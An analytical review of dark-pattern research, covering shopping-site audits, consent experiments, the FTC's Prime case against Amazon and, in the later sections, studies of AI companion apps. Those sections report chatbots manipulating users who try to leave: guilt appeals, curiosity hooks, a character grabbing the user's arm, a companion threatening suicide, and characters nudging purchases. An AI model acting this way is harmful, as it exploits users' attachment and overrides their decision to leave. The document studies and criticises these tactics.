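| Category | Example | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | "Only 3 left in stock" | 679 |
| Urgency | A countdown timer next to a discount | 481 |
| Social proof | "35 people added this item to cart" | 325 |
| Misdirection | "No thanks, I like paying full price" | 270 |
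| Obstruction | A membership that customers can cancel only by phone | 31 |
| Sneaking | A greeting card that appears in the cart unasked | 26 |
| Forced action | An account that comes with compulsory marketing emails | 6 |

To find out which messages were false, the researchers had the crawler revisit the relevant sites every four hours for five days. Of the 393 countdown timers, 157 were deceptive, because the offer was still available after the timer ran out or started again. Other sites used a random number generator to produce the number of people "currently viewing" a product, which the researchers discovered by reading the code sent to the browser. When a site generated these activity messages on its own server, the researchers had little way of knowing whether the messages were true, so they left them out of this check.

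The 11.1% is a minimum. The crawler looked for suspicious text, so it missed designs that work only through colour or size. It also skipped home pages, account pages and everything after a purchase, when most people discover how hard it is to cancel. In a test on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout from only 66.

Other counts are far higher. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer cite one study that found dark patterns in more than 95% of 200 popular Android apps, and another that found them in 297 of 300 privacy notices on news sites. These rates can't be compared directly with the rate for shops, because the studies used different lists of dark patterns and different ways of searching. A longer list or a more careful search will nearly always produce a higher number.

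### Do the designs change what people do?

Counting countdown timers can't show whether anybody bought anything because of one. To test whether dark patterns work, Luguri and Strahilevitz recruited a large sample of Americans for what looked like a privacy survey (*Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, 2021). Most of the questions were decoys, according to *How deceptive patterns can be more harmful when combined* on Brignull's website. Near the end, the survey offered participants a data protection service that would be free at first and then cost a monthly fee.

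The neutral version had two buttons, "Accept" and "Decline". The mild version offered "Accept and continue (recommended)", which was already selected, and "Other options". Participants who chose "Other options" then had to state that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. The aggressive version added several screens about identity theft, and participants had to stay on each one for at least ten seconds.

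Of the people who saw the neutral version, 11.3% accepted the offer, compared with 25.8% for the mild version and 41.9% for the aggressive one. For every 1,000 people, the mild version would bring in about 145 customers who would have turned down the same offer on the neutral page. The participants were answering a survey rather than shopping, and nobody paid for the service, so the exact percentages may not carry over to a real website, but the gaps are too large to dismiss.

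The aggressive version made people angry, but the mild version did not. A company that judged its designs by complaints would find nothing wrong with the mild version, even though it more than doubled sign-ups. People complain when they notice pressure and resent it, and someone who clicks a preselected button may not notice anything until the first payment leaves their account. Someone who sits through every warning about identity theft and still declines has more reason to complain, despite having lost no money.

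Complaint counts therefore understate the effect of mild designs, and a company that judges its designs by complaints has reason to choose mild ones. The same could easily happen with chatbots. A companion app that answers every goodbye with a slightly wistful remark might keep many people talking without annoying any of them enough to complain.

The mild version also had a bigger effect on less educated participants than on well-educated ones. A company could miss this difference if it looked only at the average effect or tested only its own staff.

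The first experiment combined several tactics, so it couldn't show which mattered. Luguri and Strahilevitz tested tactics separately in a second experiment. Hidden information, trick questions and obstruction worked best. Emotionally loaded language and claims about what other people were doing worked moderately well, but telling people to act now did not increase sign-ups.

Given this result, the most common dark patterns on shopping sites may be among the weakest. Scarcity and urgency messages made up 64% of the dark patterns that Mathur and colleagues found, while obstruction, sneaking and trick questions together made up less than 4%. The mismatch is probably partly due to the crawler rarely reaching the pages where obstruction happens. A shopper looking at the last pair of shoes in their size may also feel more urgency than someone filling in a survey. Still, ranking websites by their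 number of dark patterns could easily make a shop with five ineffective timers look worse than one with a single, very effective obstacle to cancelling.

Luguri and Strahilevitz also suggest a threshold, which Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer discuss: a design is a dark pattern if it more than doubles the acceptance rate of a neutral alternative. The reason for choosing double is that it makes the design the more likely explanation for any one person's acceptance. For the mild version, the share of acceptances due to the design is

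(25.8 − 11.3) / 25.8 ≈ 56%

If a design exactly doubled the acceptance rate, this share would be 50%. The rule is clear, but it treats rare and common choices very differently. A design that raises acceptance from 1% to 3% breaks it, while one that raises acceptance from 50% to 90% does not, although the first changes the decisions of only two people in every 100 and the second changes those of 40.

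### The case against Amazon

In June 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon over its Prime subscriptions. The FTC alleged that shoppers often had trouble finding the option to buy something without joining Prime, and that in some cases the button that completed a purchase was not clearly labeled as also starting a subscription.

Anyone with an account could have collected some of the evidence by counting the pages and clicks needed to cancel and comparing them with the one or two clicks needed to join. Amazon internally called the cancellation process Iliad, apparently after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War.

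Vice reports that cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the process, according to internal company documents obtained by the news site Insider. This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so something else may have contributed to the fall. The figure also doesn't separate people who gave up on cancelling from people who saw a reminder of the benefits and were glad to stay.

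The allegations about what managers knew are more damaging. In its original complaint, the FTC (2023) alleged that Amazon's leaders slowed, avoided and undid changes that they knew would reduce nonconsensual sign-ups, because those changes would also reduce profits. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) describes similar resistance to making cancellation simpler. Neither a crawler nor an experiment could have produced this evidence. Proof that a company found a way to reduce unwanted sign-ups and then deliberately reversed it would show that the confusing page was intentional.

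The case ended in September 2025, when Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds as the trial was starting. In announcing the settlement, the FTC quotes internal comments such as "subscription driving is a bit of a shady world", and estimates that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation affected 35 million people. It doesn't explain how it reached this number, which combines people who never meant to join with people who joined willingly and had trouble leaving. The refunds average about $43 per person across both groups.

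Under the settlement, Amazon must replace a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping" with a clear one for declining Prime, and let people cancel by the same method they used to sign up. Amazon says it had already made these changes, some of them years earlier (Axios, *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit*, 2025), and that it has "always followed the law" (Smith, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*, 2025).

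The case settled before the trial reached a verdict on the FTC's evidence. The FTC chose which internal comments to publish, and a large company will have produced many others. It is also unclear how much research on dark patterns influences such cases. *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement* describes the effect of scientific evidence on regulators' decisions as unknown.

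### Is it just marketing?

Some critics think researchers who study dark patterns worry too much about ordinary sales tactics. Long before the internet, carpet shops held closing-down sales that lasted for years, and most people put up with them.

The objection is fairly strong against the count of shopping sites. Mathur and colleagues included every countdown timer and low-stock message, whether or not it was true. They confirmed deception on 183 sites, or 1.6% of the total, compared with 11.1% in the full count. They showed that 17 of the 632 low-stock messages were false. Others may have been false too, but if a shop really does have three coats left, many customers would like to know. The researchers acknowledge a grey area, such as a timer showing how long customers have to order with free delivery.

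People often reply that websites can do cheaply and on a huge scale what a carpet shop does clumsily, especially when they test versions of a page and automatically keep whichever sells most. This is a good reason to worry more about online sales tactics, but it doesn't show which ones are wrong, because a company can use the same kind of test to find the clearest explanation of its prices.

Mathur and colleagues also don't count everything that encourages people to buy. They exclude features such as extra photographs and free returns, which do so without undermining anyone's decision. This is sensible, but it leaves open what counts as undermining a decision.

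The best test for a dark pattern is whether people end up with what they wanted. Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer describe how this would work for a confusing consent form. Researchers would give some people the original form and others a clearly worded one, and see which group's choices came closer to their actual preferences. This test could distinguish an honest advertisement for a coat from a form that signs people up for emails they don't want.

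People's preferences are unstable, and marketing is partly an attempt to change them, so researchers should ask people what they want before showing them the design. If people then choose something different, that is evidence of a dark pattern but not proof, because they may have changed their minds for a good reason.

### When the design is a generated sentence

A web page usually stays the same for long enough to inspect. Mathur and colleagues could recheck a timer four hours later, and anyone could count the clicks in Amazon's cancellation process. But a chatbot writes a new reply each time, and that reply depends on chance as well as on what the user has just written and what they said last month.

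Varied wording would defeat the method used on the shopping sites. The software ignored any word that appeared in fewer than 100 pieces of text, and it formed a cluster only from at least ten similar pieces. It would probably not group "You're leaving already?" with "I was just about to tell you something", because they share almost no words, although both put pressure on a user who is trying to leave. A model judge could group replies by meaning instead, but its mistakes would affect the count. Mathur and colleagues also couldn't check messages that a website generated on its own server. These were a small part of their study, but with most chatbots, every reply comes from the company's server.

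A small sample of replies can also easily miss a rare tactic. Suppose an app makes a guilt appeal in 1% of its replies to goodbyes. An evaluator who runs 100 independent tests has about a 37% chance of seeing none (0.99^100). With 300 tests, the chance falls to about 5%. Even at that 1% rate, if users say goodbye a million times a day, the app makes 10,000 guilt appeals daily.

The choice of test users also affects the results. A chatbot has no shared history to draw on with a new user, so it may say a polite goodbye where it would ask someone who has confided in it every night for six months to please stay. Testing only new accounts could therefore miss the manipulation, just as looking only at Amazon's sign-up page would miss any obstacles to cancelling.

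Experiments are also more complicated with chatbots. Luguri and Strahilevitz could show everyone in a group the same screens. Chatbot researchers can do the same by fixing the exact wording of a reply, but then they learn only about that wording. They can instead let the chatbot write freely and compare it with a version instructed to accept goodbyes. This is closer to what users experience, but some of the freely written replies will be harmless, which makes the manipulative ones look less effective than they are.

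Auditors can check the fixed parts of a companion app, such as its payment pages and cancellation buttons, much as they would check a website. For the conversation itself, the nearest equivalent to counting clicks is counting how many times a user has to say goodbye before the chatbot stops trying to prolong the chat. An outside evaluator can only estimate this number from test conversations, but a regulator with access to the company's logs could count it in real users' conversations.

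## Companion apps that respond to goodbye with guilt or curiosity

De Freitas and colleagues studied what happens when a user says goodbye to a chatbot. They measured how often people do this, recorded how six apps reply, and ran three experiments on how such replies affect people.

### How often people say goodbye

Most users simply close the app, but some say goodbye first. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, such as "goodbye" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot that has been online since 2008, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. The rate was 11.8% in an earlier experiment in which people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes a day.

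Farewells were more common in longer conversations, and in some of the longest they appeared more than half the time. The researchers conclude that more engaged users are more likely to say they are leaving. This is plausible, but the software scanned the whole conversation rather than just the end, so longer conversations also had more chances to contain a search term.

More attached users may also say goodbye more often. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), people who had talked to a chatbot every weekday for a month could choose to say goodbye to it at the end, though this took extra time. 44% did, and their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once. The people who said goodbye also reported much more sadness about conversations ending than those who didn't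 (65.6 compared with 35.9 on a 100-point scale). Kirk and colleagues didn't randomly assign people to the month or the single session, so the month may not explain the whole difference. But if the same is true of commercial apps, attached users are overrepresented among those who say goodbye and give the app a chance to respond.

In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas points out that people may say goodbye ten times before anyone leaves. He says the maker of an app that earns money from engagement is tempted to use that moment, because the user has just said they are about to leave.

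### The audit of six apps

For the audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion. The researchers then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the reply. They did this 200 times on each of six apps, using a new account or a fresh chat each time so that the app couldn't draw on earlier conversations. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai offer many characters, so the researchers picked popular ones at random.

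Two coauthors read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages. They add up to 401, more than the 374 manipulative replies, because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Example or description | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 128 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 79 |
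| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 74 |
| Fear of missing out | An offer to show the user a selfie | 58 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 50 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on chatting | 12 |

PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none. The study's headline figure of 37.4% (374 of 1,000 replies) excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the figure to 31.2% (374 of 1,200). Neither figure is a typical user's chance of meeting one of these tactics, because both count each app equally, however many users it has. Marketing Magazine's *Harvard Research Uncovers the Emotional Tactics Behind AI Chatbots* gives 43%, apparently from an earlier version of the study.

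The two raters agreed almost perfectly, with scores between 0.91 and 1 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But they had developed the categories themselves after reading the replies, and other people might not call all of these replies manipulative. For example, a friend could ask "Are you going somewhere?" out of interest.

The study says the tactics appear precisely when users say goodbye, but the raters coded only the replies to goodbyes. This matters for questions because *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) found that curiosity was the most frequent emotion in Replika's replies generally. If an app asks questions all the time, a question after a goodbye may not be a response to the user leaving. The researchers could have checked this by coding the four earlier replies in the same way.

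The main result would hold even if this objection were right. If pressure to respond and ignoring the goodbye were excluded, at least 288 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps would still contain another tactic. A line like "You're leaving already?" can hardly be a habit from earlier in the conversation.

Flourish gave no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes, so its true rate under these test conditions is very likely below 1.5%. De Freitas and colleagues attribute this to the app's focus on wellbeing and its ownership by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose as well as a commercial one. That may be right, but a single app can't establish it. Flourish also differs from PolyBuzz and Talkie in offering one supportive companion instead of a huge cast of characters, some of whom may be possessive by design. The difference in characters can't fully explain the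 result either, because Replika also centres on a single companion and used a manipulative tactic in almost a third of its replies.

The audit's abstract mentions "1,200 real farewells". The apps' replies were real, but a model played the user, so nobody wanted to leave. Using a simulated user matters less for an audit than for an experiment, since the app receives only the text. The bigger limitation is that every goodbye came from a user new to the app.

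### What people did after the reply

To find out whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants then had to send one of three farewells. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines based on the audit, assigned at random. (The researchers didn't test the tactic of ignoring the goodbye.) Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

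The line for fear of missing out was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It actually appeals to curiosity, and it worked far better than the other lines.

| Jessie's reply | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Curiosity hook | 97.8 | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Coercive restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 | 13.8 |
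| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

All five lines increased all three measures, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for any of the increases. The study's best-known claim is that manipulative farewells increase engagement "by up to 14×". This refers to the number of messages people sent after the curiosity hook:

(3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 ≈ 14.7

This figure is the increase divided by the baseline. The plain ratio, 3.60 / 0.23, is 15.7. Both numbers are large because the baseline is close to zero. An average of 0.23 messages means that at most 23% of people in the neutral group sent anything. If a slightly chattier goodbye had doubled that average to 0.46, the ratio would have halved to 7.8, while the absolute difference would have fallen only from 3.37 messages to 3.14.

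In absolute terms, the hook kept people for an extra 82 seconds and drew between three and four more messages from them. The effect is very large compared with how much people varied (*d* = 1.02 for time and 1.31 for messages), and it would add up over millions of goodbyes, but each user loses little time per goodbye.

People who got the curiosity hook wrote about five words per message, compared with ten for people whose arm Jessie had grabbed. The two groups wrote nearly the same number of words in total, so the curiosity hook would look much more effective to a company that counted messages than to one that counted words.

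Part of the hook's advantage may come from its form. Jessie mentions having something to say but doesn't say it, so anyone who wants to hear it has to stay and will probably reply. The neutral line, which wished people a calm and peaceful day, closed the conversation. A fairer comparison would include a plain request for a reply, such as "Before you go, did the chat load properly?" This would show how much of the effect comes from curiosity and how much from people's habit of answering when spoken to. The hook was also written in advance, so Jessie had nothing particular to say when it appeared, and on Noggle's account of manipulation that would make the curiosity misplaced.

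The participants were paid strangers who said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so staying didn't go against any decision of their own. But they had finished the required chat and didn't know they would receive a bonus for extra minutes, and most people in that position would want to leave. The experiment is probably relevant to real goodbyes, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be when someone has their own reason to leave, such as having to get up early.

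### Curiosity, anger and politeness

The researchers asked participants how angry, curious or guilty they had felt right after Jessie's reply, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing the chat. They then ran a mediation analysis, which checks whether a tactic changed a feeling and whether people who felt it more strongly stayed longer or wrote more.

Curiosity explained part of the hook's effect on time, messages and words. Anger explained part of the increase in messages and words for all five tactics, but not the increase in time. This fits the psychological theory of reactance, in which people push back to reassert their freedom when they feel someone is restricting it. One participant asked Jessie, "Are you threatening me?", a message that an engagement dashboard would count the same as a friendly one.

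Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increases. De Freitas and colleagues had partly expected the result for guilt, because people seldom feel very guilty about leaving someone they met 15 minutes ago. A message that looks like a guilt appeal can therefore work by provoking a different feeling.

Mediation results are weaker evidence than the main comparison because the researchers randomly assigned the replies but not the feelings. Participants described their feelings only after they had finished chatting, so someone who had just spent two extra minutes with Jessie may have inferred from staying that they had been curious.

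The enjoyment result is also narrow, because participants rated whether continuing would be fun, not whether it had been or whether they were glad afterwards that they had stayed. In a later experiment, these ratings averaged about 57 out of 100 with both the curiosity hook and a neutral goodbye. The hook didn't make the chat look more fun, but people didn't expect to dislike it either.

Two of the researchers read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the person sent at least one more message after the app used the tactic. In 75.4%, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. People replied politely in 42.8% of the conversations, out of curiosity in 30.5% and negatively in 14.8%, and a conversation could fall into more than one group. Everyone who answered the curiosity hook showed curiosity, often with a reply like "Sure what is it?" After coercive restraint, 32.6% reacted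 negatively.

The 75.4% figure is strong evidence that many people who stayed had not changed their minds about leaving. But it applies only to people who replied, and the equal numbers for each tactic don't reflect how many people replied to each one.

Much of the measured engagement may have been people saying goodbye again. People sent an average of 0.98 messages after the line "You're leaving already?" Someone who answers it with "Sorry, I really have to go, take care!" has sent one more message and spent perhaps 20 more seconds in the app. More than half of the people who replied to the premature exit and emotional neglect lines did so politely. When Jessie asked "Don't I matter to you at all?", one person repeated that they were leaving but still reassured her.

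Having to say goodbye to software twice is still a burden, and an odd one, but a smaller burden than being drawn into another conversation. Evaluators could separate the two by reporting how many people returned to a topic after saying goodbye and how many only repeated that they were leaving.

### Keeping people without annoying them

A company might hesitate to use these tactics if they drove customers away. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a short exchange from an imaginary app and asked how likely they would be to stop using it or warn others about it. The table below shows these ratings, on 100-point scales, alongside the extra time people stayed in the experiment with Jessie.

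| Reply to goodbye | Extra seconds | Would stop using the app | Would warn others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0 | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Curiosity hook | 82 | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Premature exit | 27 | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Pressure to respond | 39 | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Emotional neglect | 26 | 70.0 | 62.1 |
| Coercive restraint | 47 | 73.8 | 67.3 |

The curiosity hook kept people in the conversation longest and caused no measurable backlash, while emotional neglect had the smallest effect on time and annoyed people a lot. A company guided by complaints would therefore keep the hook and drop the needy and controlling lines, just as it would keep the mild website designs. Unlike those designs, the hook was the most effective tactic tested, even though it looked the mildest.

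However, the neutral reply differed between the two experiments. Jessie had wished people a peaceful day, whereas the imaginary app said only "Okay. That's all for now", which the researchers chose because it was less positive. Some people may have found it cold, and 45.6 is a fairly high score for wanting to stop using an app that has done nothing wrong. If the comparison had been a friendlier goodbye, the curiosity hook might have shown some backlash.

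The questions about legal responsibility worked less well. The researchers had planned to combine two items, on whether the company was liable and whether it deserved to be sued, but analysed them separately because the answers were barely related. Even the neutral reply scored 58 for liability, so many participants were probably giving their general opinion of companies that make AI companions.

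De Freitas says in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are "not very good at detecting" manipulation when it takes the form of a curiosity hook. His own data are more ambiguous. Participants rated all five tactics, including the hook, as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply, but they didn't hold the hook against the app.

The hook may be more dangerous because people underestimate its effect on them, which is De Freitas's view. Or they may have recognised it as a small, familiar trick and decided it didn't matter. We can't tell from the ratings which is right, because the participants were reading someone else's conversation and hadn't lost any time to it. It would help to show people how long the hook had kept them and ask whether they minded.

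The 2026 version of the study by De Freitas and colleagues adds the finding that curiosity does less to keep people in the conversation when they perceive manipulative intent. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which announces a talk by De Freitas, calls this "an important cognitive defense". A brief explanation of why apps say such things might therefore protect users from messages that provoke curiosity. It might do little against the other tactics, since people who recognize those as manipulative may get angry and write more. Showing the explanation to a random half of users would test both possibilities.

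The study is still a working paper, and no other team appears to have repeated its experiments. The researchers replicated the curiosity hook's effect with 1,160 people chosen to resemble the US population.

### First meetings and long relationships

That replication also tested whether the hook works better after a longer conversation. Half of the participants talked to the companion for five minutes and the other half for 15. The hook worked about equally well in both groups, so it evidently doesn't need much of a relationship. But the experiment only compared a short first meeting with a slightly longer one, and it tested only the hook, which arguably depends less on closeness than any of the other lines, since people can be curious about what a stranger wants to say.

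Guilt is likely to affect long-term users differently. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) quotes a description of Replika users' "guilt and shame" at abandoning a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. One interviewee in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but the companion's farewell made her second-guess everything. The failure to find an effect of guilt among people who had known Jessie for 15 minutes is therefore very weak evidence about people who have confided in a companion for a year.

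Chen and Hiniker spoke to 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with chatbots, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. The chatbots' replies to users who were leaving varied widely. When one man left for school, his companion told him to enjoy his day and said it wanted to hear about it that evening. A Character.ai companion told a woman who wanted to end the relationship that it would kill itself if she left. Another user had based the companion on a mentally ill character from a book, but the woman hadn't read the book and at first thought the companion seemed like a gentleman. She said the threat scared her a lot, even though she knew the companion wasn't real.

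Chen and Hiniker classify the first reply as "endless coaxing". That label seems harsh, because the reply lets the man go, and many people would like a partner to take an interest in their day. But the reply does encourage him to come back, so an evaluator would have to check whether he returned because he wanted to or because he felt he had to. The suicide threat is much easier to judge. The researchers interviewed 16 volunteers, some of whom they found through public posts about their relationships, so the interviews show that such replies occur but not how often.

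*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models playing companions in simulated conversations. The share of conversations with a harmful reply rose from 9.8% after one companion turn to 28.1% after seven. These figures cover 13 kinds of harm, not just replies to goodbyes, and the simulated user was deliberately trying to provoke harm, so each extra turn was also another attempt. Still, an audit that stops after four exchanges could easily miss harmful replies that come later.

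Liao and colleagues also found large differences between models. After seven turns, the failure rate was 5.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and 57.9% for Qwen3-32B, an older open model. An app that changes the model behind its characters might therefore start responding to goodbyes quite differently. De Freitas and colleagues finished their audit by May 2025, so their rates for individual apps may well be out of date.

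Real chat logs from heavy users have so far provided only correlations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to send and receive them.

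A company could test the effect of its goodbye replies by removing simulated distress and guilt-inducing language for a random half of its long-standing users. Researchers quoted in 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* already advise against using either as a default response. The company could then compare how soon people in each half left after saying goodbye and how they felt about it the next day, and check whether those with the new replies missed the old ones. This would be easier to justify than the usual experiment because it would remove a suspected manipulation instead of exposing people to one.

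## Audits of companion apps, screen by screen

Besides the conversation, users of companion apps see a shop, notifications, progress bars and payment pages, any of which can exploit their attachment to a character. Researchers have studied this wider design by going through apps screen by screen, interviewing people in relationships with chatbots, and working out which dark patterns from other products could appear in a chatbot.

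### Five apps, two annotators each

Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, audited Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi in November 2025. They started with a list of more than 130 apps, kept those that focus on simulated relationships and let users customise a character, and chose the five with the most users. These five are a small part of the market, since *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) identified 489 companion apps in Apple's and Google's stores.

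A researcher followed a script on a factory-reset Android phone and recorded the screen. In the first round, the researcher created an account and a character. In the second, they tried the free features, clicked through the settings and sent a few messages. In the third, they bought virtual currency and a subscription, tried the paid features and went through the steps to cancel. They also noted which notifications arrived after 4 and 25 hours away from the app.

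The whole team annotated the first round to learn the method. In the later rounds, two researchers independently annotated each app, recording on a form, for example, whether a screen left out necessary information. They used the welfare-based definition of a dark pattern from Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer.

| App | Information flow | Choice architecture | Other dark patterns | Anthropomorphism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
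| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 51 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 18 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 19 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 58 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 25 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 171 |

Information-flow patterns include unexplained limits on a "free" feature, and choice-architecture patterns include a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny "X". The third column covers dark patterns that weren't on the form, including pop-up ads and a diary in which Replika's character describes its day.

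Rauh and colleagues report a total of 575 annotations, but their published figures add up to only 567. The annotations include 276 dark patterns, 55 cases of stereotyping or erotic content, and 65 performance problems. A policy brief from the same team, AI Accountability Lab's *AI Companions* (2026), also reports 276 dark patterns but gives 39 performance problems instead of 65.

After comparing notes, the annotators still disagreed about 5% of the information-flow patterns, 8% of the choice-architecture patterns, 12% of the other dark patterns and 3% of the cases of anthropomorphism. Disagreement was highest for the other dark patterns partly because annotators sometimes used that category for things they were unsure about. They often agreed on what a feature did but not on whether it went too far, for example when an app rewarded users for inviting friends or locked features until they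 reached a higher level. They also disagreed about whether a character thanking the user for a purchase was a dark pattern.

These rates are less reassuring than they look, because they count only the disagreements that remained after discussion, not the times one annotator spotted something the other had missed. Using two people to find more problems is normal in this kind of inspection, and the researchers weren't aiming for full agreement. But the overlap between the two annotators' initial findings would have helped to show how much both had missed. Suppose each finds 30 patterns in an app, and 20 of these are the same. A method biologists use to estimate animal populations would put the total at about 45 (30 × 30 / 20), assuming every pattern is equally easy to spot. Together the annotators would have found 40 patterns and missed about five.

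As with shopping sites, the counts are a poor way to rank the apps. Replika has the most dark patterns (63) and Nomi the fewest (50), but annotators have more to mark in an app with more screens.

Many of the 276 dark patterns concern prices and subscriptions, and a user can overpay for a badly explained subscription without feeling anything for the character, so the total does not measure emotional manipulation. Anthropomorphism is closer to the subject, but reviewers praised it more often than they complained about it. The researchers searched 13,984 Google Play reviews and, for each behaviour in each app, read the 20 that most resembled a description of it. One Nomi user called the character both "cool and creepy". People who write reviews may not be typical, but an audit that counted every human-sounding line as a fault would miss that many of them enjoy such lines.

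### Daily rewards, relationship levels and coins

Replika, Linky and Paradot give users virtual currency the first time they open the app each day. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) reports that logging in to Replika on consecutive days builds a streak, and that users can spend the rewards on clothes, furniture or personality traits for their companion. Linky puts its daily reward on the subscription screen, so users who collect it will probably see the offers again.

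The same three apps assign a level to the user's relationship with a character. Certain actions raise the level, and higher levels unlock features such as more "intimacy". The levels may be harmless fun, but someone can also keep chatting because they are 20 points short of the next one. A company could test for both by hiding the levels from a random half of users, unlocking the same features for everyone, comparing how much each half chats, and checking whether anyone misses the levels.

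All five apps have a virtual currency, which makes it harder to see what anything costs. Skywork AI's *Linky AI* page in Apple's Australian store lists 180 coins at both $1.99 and $2.99, 360 coins at $2.99 and 14,200 coins at $149.99. A hundred coins can therefore cost from 83 cents to $1.66. Some of these prices may be special offers, but a user about to spend 100 coins on a gift for a character would struggle to work out its price in dollars. Fixed bundles also tend to leave users with a few spare coins, which gives them a reason to come back.

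The apps also contact users to bring them back. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off meant changing at least four settings on two screens. Linky also lets users message each other, and the researchers couldn't always tell whether a person or a program had written to them. In HiWaifu, users who close a chat get a pop-up suggesting similar characters, which may delay them from leaving even though the character they were talking to says nothing.

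Replika's diary describes what the character did and thought "living in their world" while the user was away. Some users will read this as fiction, but others may feel that they have left somebody alone all day. An evaluator can't tell these users apart by walking through the app, and would have to ask them what they believe and whether it affects when they log in.

### Which of these features are gambling?

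Strictly defined, gambling means staking money, or something worth money, on a chance of winning a prize of value. Linky's card draws come closest to this. Users spend coins, which cost money, to draw random cards, some rarer than others, but the cards may have no value outside the app. This is known as a gacha game, after Japanese toy vending machines. Linky's store page rates the app 18+ and lists loot boxes, a general term for such random prizes, among its contents.

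Linky also has slot machine games. Rauh and colleagues don't report the stakes or the odds, which an evaluator would most want to know. For both kinds of game, the evaluator could calculate how much users get back on average for each coin, and how often the app celebrates a result worth less than it cost (a loss disguised as a win), although the value of a card is harder to establish than that of a cash payout.

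Daily rewards and relationship levels only resemble gambling. The user stakes nothing on a daily reward and can usually see in advance what the next one will be, so it works more like a café's loyalty card. Levels depend mainly on what users do, although Paradot sometimes raised them without explanation. Both may bring people back, but we can't judge how effectively from findings about slot machines.

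Joshi and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's unpredictable replies may act as variable rewards. The comparison with slot machines seems loose, because most spins pay nothing, whereas a chatbot answers nearly every message. Conversations with friends are unpredictable too. The comparison is more convincing when users pay for each attempt, for example by spending coins on one generated picture after another until the character looks right. An evaluator could test this by making the pictures more consistent, but no better on average, for a random half of users and comparing how many pictures each half buys.

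### Characters that help with sales and cancellations

Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion reacts happily when the user buys something for it. According to a complaint against the company, cited by Joshi and colleagues, Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies". When the user couldn't open one without paying, the companion replied, "Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together". This resembles the curiosity hook in the farewell experiments, except that the user has to pay to satisfy their curiosity.

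Rauh and colleagues also told a character in each app that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character wrote, "Wait, please don't go! I value our friendship and would miss you deeply". Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" Replika's asked what was making the user want to cancel their chats. HiWaifu's character sent a slightly guilt-inducing message but then walked away. Paradot's sent only a picture of itself with a blank expression.

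These replies come from a single message to each app, so HiWaifu and Paradot might easily have looked worse on another day. Nomi's reply shows that a character can claim to value its friendship with a user who has just created it, but not how often this happens or whether it stops anyone from leaving.

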